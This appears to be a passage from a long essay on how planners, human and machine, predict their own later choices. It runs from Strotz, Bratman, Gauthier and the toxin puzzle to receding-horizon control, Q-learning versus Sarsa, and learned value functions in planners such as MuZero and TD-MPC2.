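Ties can matter even when they seem unlikely, because an agent may have reason to aim for one. Suppose the reviewer will prefer television to writing by 2 units. She can bet on herself to deliver, but wants to keep the stake as small as possible. If she would write in a tie, the best stake is 2. Otherwise she needs to stake more than 2, and she has no best option, because for any such stake a slightly smaller one would also work. A theorist can assume that her later self breaks ties in favour of her earlier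 self. But with three or more successive choices there are several earlier selves, and they may want different things. Ahn, Iijima and Sarver (2021) describe Strotz's model as discontinuous and therefore ill-defined when there are more than two periods of choice, even for a fully sophisticated agent.

Uncertainty about later preferences is more common. Strotz left it out of his calculations but thought it explained why people don't precommit more often. Someone who doesn't know what she will want, or what opportunities she will have, is willing to give something up to keep her options open. The reviewer's bet is a nuisance if a much more important task turns up on Saturday.

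O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that a little doubt can also stop an agent from giving in early, because a small amount of uncertainty is known to sustain cooperation in some repeated games. They warn that the comparison is imperfect. But in the film example, the doubt has to be fairly large. Let r be her probability, in week 2, that she would hold out in week 3 and see the best film. Waiting is then worth half of 13r + 8(1 − r), or 4 + 2.5r, which is more than 5 only if r is above 0.4.

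### What the agent has to know about itself

The reviewer needs only one number, q, because only one later choice matters and she knows the value of each outcome. If she can also bet on herself, she needs a second number for what she would do if she took the bet. In the four-week task, the agent needs a forecast for every week in which the report might still be unwritten, including weeks by which she will have written it.

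She can work out those forecasts from a rule, such as "I will always halve future costs", and the rule doesn't have to be exact. She will wait in week 3 if she multiplies future costs by less than 8/13, or about 0.62. If the true figure is 0.5 and she believes it is 0.6, she still foresees the delay and writes in week 2. But if she believes it is 0.65, she expects to write in week 3, so she waits in week 2, waits again in week 3, and incurs the cost of 13, just as she would if she didn't know about her bias at all. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention people like this, who know they have a bias but underestimate it.

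The rule must also specify how the agent will forecast. In week 1 the sophisticated agent waits safely only because she expects to be sophisticated in week 2. If she wrongly thought she would be naive from then on, she would expect to delay until week 4. She would compare 3 now with 6.5 later, write immediately and lose only 3. A wrong forecast can therefore give a better result than a correct one.

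The most demanding self-model is a full simulation, which reproduces what the agent will know, want and predict at each later choice. Each simulated self may also have to simulate the selves after it. This regress ends if there is a last choice, but the simulation can still be large. Twenty successive yes-or-no choices can unfold in more than a million ways, and a planner that remembers its past might choose differently in each.

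## The view that a plan settles later choices

Forecasting every later choice quickly becomes a lot of work, and most people don't try. Someone who has decided to write a review on Saturday asks when she will read the paper and what she will have to cancel, but she doesn't usually ask how likely she is to write the review. Several philosophers of action think she is right not to ask, because her decision has already settled what she will do.

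### Plans as fixed points

The best-known account of this kind is Bratman's (1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans. If the reviewer only wants to write on Saturday, however strongly, she may weigh writing against a hike whenever a friend suggests one. Once she intends to write, the question is closed. Bratman (2017) says in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* that plans settle practical issues, pose problems about means, filter the solutions and guide action. Her intention gives her the problem of finding four free hours, rules out the hike because she can't do both, and gets her to her desk on Saturday. Her probability of writing, q, plays no part in any of this.

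Bratman thinks that plans settle later choices well only if the planner meets certain requirements, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists in its entry on intention. Her intentions should be consistent with each other and with her beliefs. She should intend whatever she believes is necessary for her ends, and she should not reopen settled questions too easily. Bratman originally defended these requirements on practical grounds. People who meet them can decide in advance for moments when they will have no time to think, or will think badly. They can also carry out long projects and coordinate with others.

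The argument also applies to machines. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) outlined a design for an artificial agent with limited time and computing power. A major role of plans in this design is to limit how much further reasoning the agent must do. An agent that predicted all its later choices again before each step would lose much of that benefit.

It is less clear why the reviewer should follow her plan on Saturday if television then looks better. Bratman denies that her intention is an extra reason to write. Such a reason would be too weak, because other reasons could outweigh it in the ordinary way, and also too strong, because a foolish decision, such as one to rewrite the student's whole paper, could help to justify itself. Critics reply that if the intention adds no reason, following it may be a useful habit that sometimes makes her act irrationally. Bratman later argued that keeping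 to one's plans is also part of governing one's own life, which has value in itself. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answers the objection.

A plan settles a later choice only while the agent keeps to it. Hieronymi mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who tries to treat his decision to stop gambling as fixing the future without further effort from him. On her reading, he wants the decision to be independent of him, as a prediction would be, and he is deceiving himself.

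### Resolute choice

In Bratman's account, a planning agent normally does not reconsider a choice that its plan has settled. McClennen and Gauthier go further and hold that a resolute chooser can reconsider the choice and still be rational in following the plan.

McClennen objects that sophisticated choosers pay for control they could have had for free. In *The feasibility of resolute choice*, a chapter of his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, he describes an agent who pays an entrepreneur for a service she could have performed herself. She would have done better without the entrepreneur however events turned out. If the reviewer's bet costs her 1 and makes her certain to write, she gets 9, while a resolute reviewer writes without betting and gets 10. The sophisticated reviewer pays because she accepts separability, the principle that she should treat what remains of a problem on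 Saturday as if it were a new problem. McClennen takes the wasted payment as a reason to reject this principle.

Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) argues from a story adapted from David Hume. You and I are farmers who would both gain by harvesting together. My crops ripen next week and yours a week later. You will help me only if you expect me to help you in return, but I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so I gain nothing by helping you after you have helped me. You are a good judge of sincerity, and I am a poor liar. If I always choose the act with the best consequences from the time of choice onward, I can't sincerely assure you that I will help, so we each harvest alone.

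The reviewer would face the same problem if the student offered to check her data this week in return for a review on Saturday. Suppose she gets 6 without the exchange, 10 if she takes the help and writes the review, and 12 if she takes the help and doesn't write it. On Saturday, she does better by 2 if she doesn't write it. If she knows she won't write it for that reason, she can't sincerely assure the student that she will, so she gets 6.

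Gauthier accepts that it would be useful for such a person to be what others call irrational about keeping her word, but he thinks "irrational" misdescribes her. He judges a way of deliberating by its whole effect on how well her life goes, including the effect of acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. His test for honouring an assurance is whether, when the time comes, she expects honouring it to leave her better off than if she had given none.

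The reviewer should therefore write, because 10 is more than 6. If the paper turns out to be so long that writing would leave her with only 5, the assurance was foolish and she may break it. If she learns that the student would have settled for a shorter review, she should still write the full one. Gauthier compares this to offering $100 for something its owner would have sold for $50. The buyer should still pay, because nobody would deal with a buyer who paid only when satisfied that the offer had been the best possible.

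Even on this view, the agent needs a belief about her later act. Gauthier says that someone who gives a sincere assurance must intend to honour it and believe that she will. In his account, she can believe this because she knows that she is rational and that honouring it will be rational. A sophisticated chooser works out her later act in much the same way, from what she will then have most reason to do, but she and Gauthier's agent disagree about what those reasons will be.

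Richard Holton's account of resolutions depends less on such calculations. He defines a resolution as an intention formed to resist inclinations that a person expects to have later, and weakness of will as being too ready to abandon a resolution. The reviewer foresees on Monday that television will tempt her, so she resolves not to reconsider. She has to predict the temptation, but not whether she will give in.

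Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, criticises both Holton and Bratman, and asks why the agent's view on Saturday shouldn't determine what is rational on Saturday. He answers that committing oneself involves expecting one's later self to be "swept along" by a story it is taking part in. This explains resolve, but it puts an expectation about oneself back into the commitment.

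Some people seem to choose resolutely. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* used data from an experiment that recorded people's decisions and how they valued the decision problems. Most participants were naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated. This makes it hard to dismiss resolute choice as a philosopher's invention, but it doesn't show that the resolute participants were right to trust themselves.

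### The toxin puzzle

If a plan could settle any later act within the agent's power, a person should be able to intend to do almost anything for a large enough reward. Kavka (1983) tests this in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten tomorrow morning, hours before you are due to drink. You may then change your mind and keep the money.

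| | Drink the toxin | Don't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink at midnight | $1,000,000 and a day of illness | $1,000,000 |
| Don't intend to drink at midnight | A day of illness | Nothing |

The best outcome is to intend to drink and then not do so, but you can't plan on that, because if you are planning to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. Precommitment would solve the problem, such as signing away all your assets to a political party you dislike if you fail to drink, but the contract forbids it. The contract also forbids hiring a hypnotist or arranging to forget the facts. You know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.

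Kavka concludes that you can't form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. An intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act itself, and here all the reasons are for having the intention. He argues that reasons for action constrain intention much as evidence constrains belief. Nobody can believe something just because believing it would be beneficial.

Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model to find the best course of action. He judges that the action it identifies as best is irrational, which makes the model useless to a rational player. The table above has a similar limitation, because it shows four outcomes but not which of them a person can choose as a plan.

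Gauthier's approach gives a different answer. One of his principles, as MacIntosh (2022) lists them, is that it is rational to intend an act only if one can expect that doing it will be rational, which agrees with Kavka. But someone who intends to drink, and drinks, ends up ill for a day and a million dollars richer, which leaves her better off than if she had never formed the intention. By Gauthier's test, drinking is therefore rational, so she can intend it. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier and McClennen for how they connect rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it. It is hard to accept that a person with the money already in the bank should make herself ill for no further gain.

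Bratman's position lies between these. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 2009) discusses the puzzle together with ordinary temptation, and distinguishes the two by what the agent would later regret. Hinchman (2017) finds this solution particularly compelling in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*. Someone who doesn't drink the toxin has nothing to regret the next day, but the reviewer who watches television will regret it on Sunday, when the student has no review. She therefore has a reason to keep to her plan that the toxin drinker lacks. But she has to predict how she will feel about her choice, even if she doesn't predict what she will choose.

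Philosophers also disagree about why the intention fails. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, the agent expects that, when the time comes, she will have no motivating reason that could explain her drinking intentionally. Others think she can't intend to drink because she doesn't believe she will. On either explanation, she foresees something about herself in the afternoon that a decision at midnight doesn't change. The reviewer's case is easier because the student's job offer will still be a good reason to write on Saturday.

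### Does intending include believing?

Paul Grice noticed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not." A simple explanation is that a person who intends to do something believes that she will. Philosophers who hold this are called cognitivists about intention. If they are right, the reviewer who settles what she will do on Saturday also comes to believe that she will do it.

In *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, Clark separates strong cognitivists, such as David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, who identify an intention with a belief, from weak cognitivists, who hold only that an intention brings the belief with it. Velleman's early view was that an intention is an expectation that makes itself true, an idea Joyce builds on in his account of deliberation. Gilbert Harman holds that an intention is a belief about one's action that can guide and motivate that action through practical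 thought. In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler say that to intend to do something simply is to believe, on the basis of practical reasoning, that one will do it.

Cognitivism would explain Bratman's requirements in terms of beliefs. If the reviewer intends to spend all Saturday writing and all Saturday hiking, she has inconsistent beliefs about Saturday. If she believes that she will write and that she can't write without reading the paper, but doesn't believe that she will read it, she has missed an obvious consequence of her beliefs. Bratman objects that she could repair this just by coming to believe that she will read the paper, when she needs to intend to read it. He also objects that if people generally tended to make their expectations come true, as Velleman supposes, someone who expected to trip over a step would be motivated to trip.

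It is also unclear what entitles the reviewer to the belief. Her record supports a q of about 0.5, and deciding to write seems a poor reason to become sure that she will. Grice called forming such a belief without enough prior evidence "licensed wishful thinking". He thought that people instead infer what they will do from the state of their will and what they know about their abilities. On that account, the reviewer uses her intention as evidence to predict what she will do later.

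Harman and Velleman reply, much as Joyce does, that a belief can supply its own evidence by making itself true. Critics compare this to the case of someone who has no evidence that he can leap a chasm but knows that he would succeed if he believed he could. It is doubtful that he could acquire the belief in that way, or that the belief would be rational. Setiya suggests that knowing how to do something can exempt a person from the usual demand for prior evidence. The reviewer knows how to write a review, but her record casts doubt on whether she will write it.

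Only Grice's version makes the belief a self-prediction in the ordinary sense of a conclusion from evidence. Anscombe drew a related contrast between mistakes of judgement and mistakes of performance. If a person fails to do what she intended, and had no false beliefs about how to do it, her mistake is one of performance. This seems right about intention, but it doesn't help anyone who relied on the reviewer. The student loses the job offer whichever kind of mistake the reviewer made.

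Bratman rejects the link between intention and belief. Like the forgetful man with the bills, someone can intend to stop at the bookshop on his way home while doubting that he will remember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a weakness in the reply that such a man intends only to try, since he may not even believe that he will try. Setiya proposes, more cautiously, that forming an intention makes a person more confident than she would otherwise be that she will act. The reviewer's decision might raise q from 0.5 to 0.7 without making her certain.

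If Bratman is right, intentions can do their work without a forecast, but the agent may still need one for other decisions. Suppose that the reviewer has accepted and intends to write. For a cost of 1, she can arrange for a colleague to read the paper on Sunday if she fails, which would restore the second-rate job offer worth 6. If she treats her writing as settled, the arrangement looks like a waste, since she would get 9 instead of 10. If q is 0.5, the comparison is different:

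value without the colleague = 10 × 0.5 = 5

value with the colleague = 10 × 0.5 + 6 × 0.5 − 1 = 7

The arrangement is worth making whenever q is below 5/6. So she can turn down the hike just because she intends to write, but she should consider her doubts when deciding whether to ask the colleague. A planner that treated its intentions as certain for every purpose would never arrange a backup in case it failed to act.

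### Resolving against the evidence

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić defends a stronger form of self-trust for promises and resolutions to do things that people often fail to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that a person can form the "practical belief" that she will do something without knowing that her intention will be effective, provided she knows that carrying it out is up to her. Hieronymi reports that, on his view, she should treat her poor record as evidence that the act is difficult and plan accordingly, rather than use it to predict whether she will succeed.

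The reviewer could then accept and sincerely believe that she will write the review. She would learn from her five missed reviews to read the paper on Thursday and leave her phone in another room on Saturday. This is a sensible use of the record, and a person who thought only about the odds of her writing it might overlook it.

Hieronymi agrees that the record should inform the reviewer's plans but thinks it may support a prediction too. She also doubts that the problem is difficulty. Writing the review might be the easiest way to help the student if the reviewer could count on herself to do it, but she is likely to change her mind. Even if she is entitled to discount the evidence of failure, she might still find it convincing.

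Hieronymi allows some people to defy a prediction. When an oracle tells Oedipus that he is fated to kill his father, he can reasonably resolve not to, because his resolve was never in doubt. But Hieronymi thinks it would be irresponsible for a procrastinator simply to resolve harder, because his resolve is in doubt and other people will bear the consequences if it fails.

We can test the reviewer's belief by asking how confident a well-informed colleague would be that she will write. If reading the paper early and putting the phone away would raise her chance of writing to 0.9, the colleague can become more confident too, and the reviewer's belief no longer goes much against the evidence. If these measures would change nothing, the colleague should stay at 0.5. The reviewer may still be entitled in some sense to believe that she will write, but accepting remains a worse prospect for the student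 than declining.

### Planning on what present intentions secure

Securitism is a compromise between treating later acts as settled and forecasting them all. An agent plans on the later acts that her present intentions would bring about, and treats the rest of her future as fixed. Holly Goldman developed a version in 1978, and Douglas Portmore gave the view its name and its fullest form in 2011. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a changed version of Professor Procrastinate to show how securitism differs from actualism. If this professor agreed to write the review, she would do so by deciding to make a false promise, and she wouldn't write it. But she could decide now to accept and write, and if she did, she would follow through. Goldman's earlier, actualist principle implies that the professor should decline, because accepting would lead to no review. Goldman's 1978 view implies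 that she should accept, because she could make a better decision now and it would work.

Goldman reached this view partly by thinking about simultaneous acts. Jones is driving behind a slow truck in a tunnel and is about to change lanes illegally without accelerating. If she takes it as given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, because that disrupts traffic less. If she takes it as given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane. But if she both accelerates and stays in her lane, she will hit the truck. She should choose the two acts together instead of predicting one to choose the other, and the best combination is to stay in her lane and not accelerate.

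For later acts, Portmore considers the attitudes the agent could have now as well as her intentions. She needn't be able to intend every detail. A student may be able to secure a doctorate before she can intend to write about an idea she hasn't studied. But the attitudes must be permissible. If Doug could make sure of eating a healthy dinner at six only by irrationally believing, at two, that his life depends on it, he can't secure the dinner in Portmore's sense. This creates a difficulty for resolving against the evidence. If the reviewer's resolve would work only because she was unreasonably sure of it, securitism wouldn't let her plan on it.

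Critics say securitism excuses too much. Jacob Ross considers a case like that of Sally, a good person whom kidnappers will corrupt. Nothing she can intend now would stop her from killing at least one person in five years, although she will be able to refrain when the time comes. Portmore's view implies that she may now plan to kill one person but must kill nobody when the day arrives. Ross thinks a theory shouldn't prescribe an act in advance and then withdraw the prescription. A securitist can answer that Sally should treat a future she can't control now as she would treat another person's future.

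Under securitism, the reviewer does better to ask how often she delivers after making a particular kind of plan than how often she delivers overall. Suppose that, of her last ten reviews, she delivered all four for which she put a day in her calendar, but only one of the six she accepted with a vague plan to find time. Her overall record is five out of ten, but with a vague plan her chance of writing is about 1/6, so accepting that way is worth about 1.7. Four successes are thin evidence for the calendar plan, but a common rule that adds one success and one failure to the record gives a chance of 5/6, which makes accepting with a date worth about 8.3, so she should accept and fix the date.

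She has still predicted that she will write if she accepts with this plan, though she has avoided asking what she will choose on Saturday as if the plan made no difference. Portmore's theory concerns what is secured, whether or not the agent knows it, but an agent who wants to follow the theory has to estimate what is secured. Her estimate is a conditional self-prediction, which the crowding-out thesis allows, and it rests on evidence about how reliably she acts on her intentions.

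An agent might try to avoid even this by treating any sufficiently reliable intention as certain. This does little harm in a short plan. If the reviewer would carry out a dated plan with probability 0.95, accepting is worth 9.5, and rounding that up to 10 won't mislead her. But if the review took ten sessions, and she had a 0.95 chance of completing each one after completing those before it, her chance of finishing would be 0.95¹⁰, or just under 0.6. She should then decline, even though each session on its own seemed reliable enough to treat as certain.

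People rarely calculate this way, and Hieronymi thinks they don't have to. She suggests that we are entitled by default to rely on our own agency, so a person may go straight from her reasons for acting to a view of what she will do, until experience shows her wrong. The reviewer has lost that entitlement for casual promises, but not for reviews she has set a date for, since she has never missed one.

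## Does replanning remove the need to predict later actions?

Engineers often build machines that rely on their plans much less than the reviewer relies on hers. Such a machine plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, checks the result and plans again. It discards most of the steps it plans, but a wrong assumption about its later actions can still lead it to the wrong first step, because it chooses that step based on what would follow.

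### Three procedures

Control theory is the study of how to steer a system, such as a heater or an aircraft, towards a target. As *Physical AI* (2026) explains, an open-loop controller selects its inputs without measuring the outcome while it runs, while a closed-loop controller uses observations to revise them. A heater on a timer is open-loop, and a heater with a thermostat is closed-loop. Many machines are in between, such as a robot arm that carries out a short stored movement between observations.

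*FICO* (2025), which concerns planning paths for many agents at once, defines an open-loop plan as one in which each action can depend on the starting state but not on any later one, and a closed-loop policy as one in which each action can depend on the state when it is taken.

The usual way to find the best closed-loop policy is to solve the Bellman equation. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give a standard form of it:

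Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average over s′ of [the highest Q(s′, a′)]

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward. The next state, s′, may depend partly on chance, so the equation takes an average. The agent then chooses another action, a′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. If the problem has a last step, a planner can solve the equation by backward induction, starting at that step and working back.

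The words "the highest" contain an assumption about the agent's later actions, which is that it will see where it has ended up and do the best thing available there. A second equation drops this assumption. It values an action by what the agent will do under some policy π, good or bad:

Qπ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × average over s′ of [Qπ(s′, a′), with a′ chosen by π]

Accepting is worth 10 under the first equation if writing is the best thing the reviewer can do on Saturday, and 5 under the second if her policy is to write half the time. Possibilists and actualists disagree about which value she should act on.

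Receding-horizon replanning, which engineers call model predictive control when the planner uses a model of the system, works as follows:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Search for the best sequence of actions over the next few steps.
3. Carry out the first action.
4. Discard the rest and return to step 1.

The machine's behaviour is closed-loop, because each action depends on a fresh observation. But in its usual form the calculation in step 2 is open-loop. *SACBP* (2020), a paper on planning for robots, notes that such methods don't account for later feedback when they plan. The three procedures therefore make different assumptions:

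| | What it works out | What it assumes about later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop plan | One sequence | The agent will carry out the sequence, whatever it observes |
| Closed-loop policy | A rule for every state | The agent will respond to what it observes by following the rule |
| Receding-horizon replanning | One sequence, of which it uses the first action | The agent will carry out the sequence, although it will actually plan again |

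### Two doors and a sign

The assumption in the last row can lead to a lower reward. Suppose a robot can take a route to two doors. One door gives a reward of 10 and the other gives nothing, and each is equally likely to be the one with the reward. A sign along the route shows which door has the reward. The robot could instead go somewhere else and get a guaranteed reward of 7.

If the robot fixes its door in advance, the route is worth

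0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

If it reads the sign and goes to the door that pays, it gets 10 either way, so the route is worth 10.

A receding-horizon planner compares three sequences: the sure 7, the route followed by the left door, and the route followed by the right door. The last two are worth 5 each, so it takes the 7. But if it had taken the route, it would have replanned at the sign, picked the correct door and earned 10. It can make this mistake even with a perfect model of the world that includes the sign, because it doesn't predict that it will replan.

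It needn't be certain that it will replan. Let r be the probability that it reads the sign and acts on it, and suppose that it otherwise keeps to the door it first picked. The route is then worth

10r + 5(1 − r) = 5 + 5r

This is more than 7 when r is above 0.4. Like the reviewer's q, r is a conditional self-prediction. The Bellman equation in effect sets r to 1, which would be a mistake for a robot whose camera often fails or one that has no time to think again before it reaches the doors.

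A closed-loop planner decides now on the rule "go to the door the sign shows". If the robot stores this rule and follows it, the rule settles what it will do, and the planner doesn't predict anything. If the robot will instead work out its action afresh at the sign, the rule is a forecast of what that later calculation will recommend.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, gives a similar example with two moves, each up or down. Going down first is worth 20 whatever comes next. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one state, going up next earns 30 and going down earns nothing, and in the other state these rewards are swapped. Either fixed sequence that starts with "up" is therefore worth 15 on average, so the best fixed sequence starts with "down". An agent that expects to see which state it has reached before choosing its second move will go up first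 and get 30.

*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) reports a test of this in a simulated maze. A prize is in one of two places, and a cue shows which. After visiting the cue, the agent restarts from a random position, so its next moves must suit both the cue and the new position. The reward is 1 for the prize, −1 for the wrong place and 0.33 for a safe exit. Two planners that let later actions depend on later states won the prize in 98 and 95 of 100 episodes. A version of the first planner that chose later actions without regard to later states won the prize only once, although it replanned after every step and visited the cue in every episode. A standard planner that scored fixed sequences of actions won 12 times.

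In this maze, allowing for later choices was not enough by itself to make an agent visit the cue. One agent could make its later actions depend on later states but gave no separate weight to gaining information. It never visited the cue and won 44 times, about as often as it would have by guessing. An agent in the maze has to go out of its way to visit the cue, whereas the robot passes the sign on its route.

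### Why replanning usually works anyway

*Planning for robotic exploration based on forward simulation* (2015) cites a theorem that an agent that replans, repeatedly recalculating its best fixed sequence of actions, does at least as well on average as one that calculates the sequence once and sticks to it. The two-door robot is consistent with this, since it gets 7 with or without replanning. The theorem doesn't establish how far either agent falls short of the best closed-loop policy, which gets 10 in the two-door example.

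The shortfall is often small. According to *Experiments with Tractable Feedback in Robotic Planning under Uncertainty* (2020), when random disturbances are slight, the expected cost of even a fixed plan exceeds the minimum by an amount that shrinks with the square of the disturbances' size, so halving them cuts the excess to about a quarter. A drone in a light breeze, for example, will make small corrections that hardly affect which route is best. The two-door problem is different because what the robot learns from the sign completely changes what it should do.

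Planning for every contingency also takes a lot of computation. If a machine makes ten choices and sees one of two signals between consecutive choices, a fixed sequence has ten actions, but a complete policy has to cover 1,023 situations. *SACBP* mentions quadrotors that follow set paths and cars that drive fast on dirt as successes for receding-horizon methods. In such tasks, planning quickly matters more than covering every contingency.

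But replanning does not help an agent whose later choices will be worse than its plan. Strotz's man was already replanning every year, and a naive reviewer can replan on Saturday and still choose television. She and the robot both assume they will carry out the rest of the plan. She overrates her first step because her later choice will be worse than planned, while the robot underrates its first step because its later choice will be better.

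### Learning on the edge of a cliff

An agent can also err by assuming that its later actions will be better than they are. Two algorithms from reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, show how. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a) and adjust one of them after each step. Q-learning moves the estimate towards

reward + γ × value of the best action in the next state

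Sarsa, which takes its name from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, moves it towards

reward + γ × value of the action the agent takes next

A standard textbook task called cliff walking shows the difference. The agent has to cross a grid from a start square to a goal, and a cliff runs along the straight line between them. Each step gives a reward of −1. Stepping off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. To explore while learning, both agents move at random one time in ten and otherwise make the move with the highest estimated value. Neither discounts later rewards.

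Q-learning learns the shortest path, along the edge, which is safe if every later move is the best one. But the agent moves at random with probability 0.1, and one random move in four goes over the cliff, so each step along the edge carries a 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 chance of a fall, which lowers the expected reward by 2.5. Sarsa's estimates include those falls, so it learns a longer path further from the edge. It gets more reward per attempt during training than Q-learning, even though Q-learning's path is better for an agent that never moves at random.

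The correct assumption depends on how the agent will act later. If the designer switches exploration off after training, Q-learning's path is better. If exploration fades gradually during training, both algorithms eventually learn the path along the cliff's edge.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a task in which the agent's choice makes its later actions worse. The agent can collect gold worth 50, which ends the episode. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5, but it will then act at random 90 per cent of the time. Q-learning values drinking as though the agent would walk straight to the gold afterwards.

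Langlois and Everitt trained several algorithms on a smaller version of this task, in which the random moves tend to lead away from the gold. Q-learning learned to drink the whisky. So did Virtual Sarsa, which learns from the move the agent's policy selected, even when the agent makes a different one. Empirical Sarsa, which learns from the move the agent actually made, avoided the whisky. The reviewer can similarly judge her future Saturdays by what she intended to do on past ones or by what she did.

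Langlois and Everitt show that Empirical Sarsa allows for interference with its later actions but ignores interference with its current one. The philosopher Levi recommends a similar division, in which an agent may forecast its later choices but treats its present one as open.

A fourth algorithm, an evolution strategy, also avoided the whisky, though it never estimated the value of later actions. It tries out whole policies and favours those that earn the most reward. Policies that lead the agent to drink earn less, so the method moves away from them. Selection can therefore produce an agent that allows for its own later failings without predicting them. But this takes many trials, and the reviewer has to answer this invitation now.

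### What happens beyond the horizon

A receding-horizon planner makes a further assumption about everything after its last planned step. Suppose a machine has a leaking pump. The leak costs 0.3 a day, and a repair costs 1 and stops the leak at once. A planner that looks two days ahead compares three plans:

- Repairing the pump today costs 1.
- Repairing it tomorrow costs 0.3 + 1 = 1.3.
- Leaving it for both days costs 0.6.

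The machine leaves the pump alone and makes the same calculation the next day. After ten days, losses from the leak total 3. The machine's preferences never change and nothing unexpected happens, but it procrastinates just as O'Donoghue and Rabin's naive agent does.

The usual remedy is to add a terminal cost, an estimate of the costs that will arise after the horizon. For a leaking pump, the right figure depends on what the machine will do then. It is 1 if the machine will repair the pump immediately, and 2.4 if it will run for eight more days without repairing it. The total cost of leaving the pump for two days is then 1.6 or 3, and repairing it today is better in both cases. A rough terminal cost is therefore often good enough, but it still contains an assumption about the machine's later behaviour.

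Engineers also use terminal constraints, which rule out any plan that doesn't end in a safe state. A self-driving car might consider only paths that leave it able to stop without hitting anything. It seldom carries out the stop, because it usually finds a new plan first. If it finds none, it must finish the old plan and stop. Unlike the other uses of later actions, this one doesn't require the car to estimate how likely it is to stop.

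When rewards replace costs, the terminal cost becomes a terminal value. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, write the score of a plan with H steps as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ⁻¹ + γᴴV

where the r terms are the predicted rewards and V is the value of the state the plan ends in. If H is 3 and γ is 0.99, V keeps 97 per cent of its weight. In a long task, most of the score may then come from V.

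### Planners that learn from their own behaviour

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) points out that designers can rarely work out V by hand, so most leading planners learn it. A learned V describes what happens when some agent continues from a given state, and systems differ in whether that agent is the one that will actually act.

MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered Go, chess and Atari games, chooses each move by searching through possible continuations. One network suggests moves and is trained to match the moves the search favoured. A second network estimates the value, V, of a position. In board games, it learns from the results of games that MuZero played using the search, so V reflects how well the whole program plays, including its search.

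The first of these networks also gives probabilities for MuZero's current possible moves, and the search examines the more probable ones more thoroughly. Rabinowicz suggested that people could use act credences in the same way, and both uses risk neglecting a good option.

Dreamer, another line of systems, trains a policy network in simulations run by its world model. When Dreamer acts, the network picks each action directly, without further planning. The same network acts in both the simulated future and the real one, so only the situations it encounters can differ.

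TD-MPC2 is less consistent. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Guo et al., 2025) describes how it works. It draws many short action sequences, some of them from a policy network, and scores each one with a world model and a learned value function, V. It improves the best ones over several rounds, carries out one action and starts again. But V estimates how well the policy network would do if it chose every action after the end of the plan, when in fact the planner will still be choosing them. This hardly matters in simple tasks, because the network performs about as well as the planner. When the task is to make a simulated humanoid or dog run, the network performs much worse, so the planner scores its options as if a weaker agent would choose the later actions.

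V may be inaccurate even for the weaker agent. Lin and colleagues compared V with the rewards the policy network actually earned and found it 15 per cent too high in a task with 4 controls and 2,159 per cent too high in a running task with 61. They attribute the error to the planner, which collects the training data and avoids the network's bad moves, so V never learns how bad those moves are. They therefore trained the policy network to stay close to the planner's recorded behaviour, which considerably improved performance on the hardest humanoid tasks.

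Wang and colleagues trained the policy network to imitate the planner instead. On the seven hardest movement tasks, their system needed about 90,000 steps to perform well, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. To find out why, they used the imitating network only to suggest sequences to the planner, while V still described the old network. This didn't improve performance, but having V describe the imitating network did.

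The planner may have gained from a more accurate view of its own later behaviour. It may also have gained because V's values were closer to the best achievable, which they probably were, since the imitating network was a better policy than the old one. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A cleaner test would make the planner worse and check whether a V that reflects the decline leads to better first steps than one that doesn't.

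Spieler and Behnke's system keeps more of its earlier plans. To make each new plan, it blends the actions it had already planned with new ones from its policy network, then improves the result. With five candidate sequences and one round of improvement, it calls its world model 15 times per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's planner. Bratman argued that plans save an agent from reasoning everything out again. Earlier plans do that here, although the system can change them at every step.

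### Is such a network a self-prediction?

A network trained on an agent's own behaviour may have learned which actions are best for the agent instead of which actions it will take, so the network's outputs aren't necessarily self-predictions. When the agent is competent, its best actions and its actual actions are hard to tell apart.

We can distinguish an estimate of the agent's future behaviour from an estimate of the best behaviour by changing what the agent will do without changing what would be best. The whisky does this, since walking straight to the gold is still best after drinking. After some further experience, only an estimate of the agent's own behaviour should change. Empirical Sarsa's estimate does change, while those of Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do not.

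The training rules suggest how the learned planners would do:

- TD-MPC2 should fail. It updates V using the action its policy network would take next, not the one the machine took, which is what Virtual Sarsa does.
- Wang and colleagues' system should give a mixed result. Its network imitates what the planner selects, so it would register a planner with less time to search, but not a faulty motor that alters the action afterwards.
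- MuZero's value network should pass, because it learns from the results of moves that MuZero really made.

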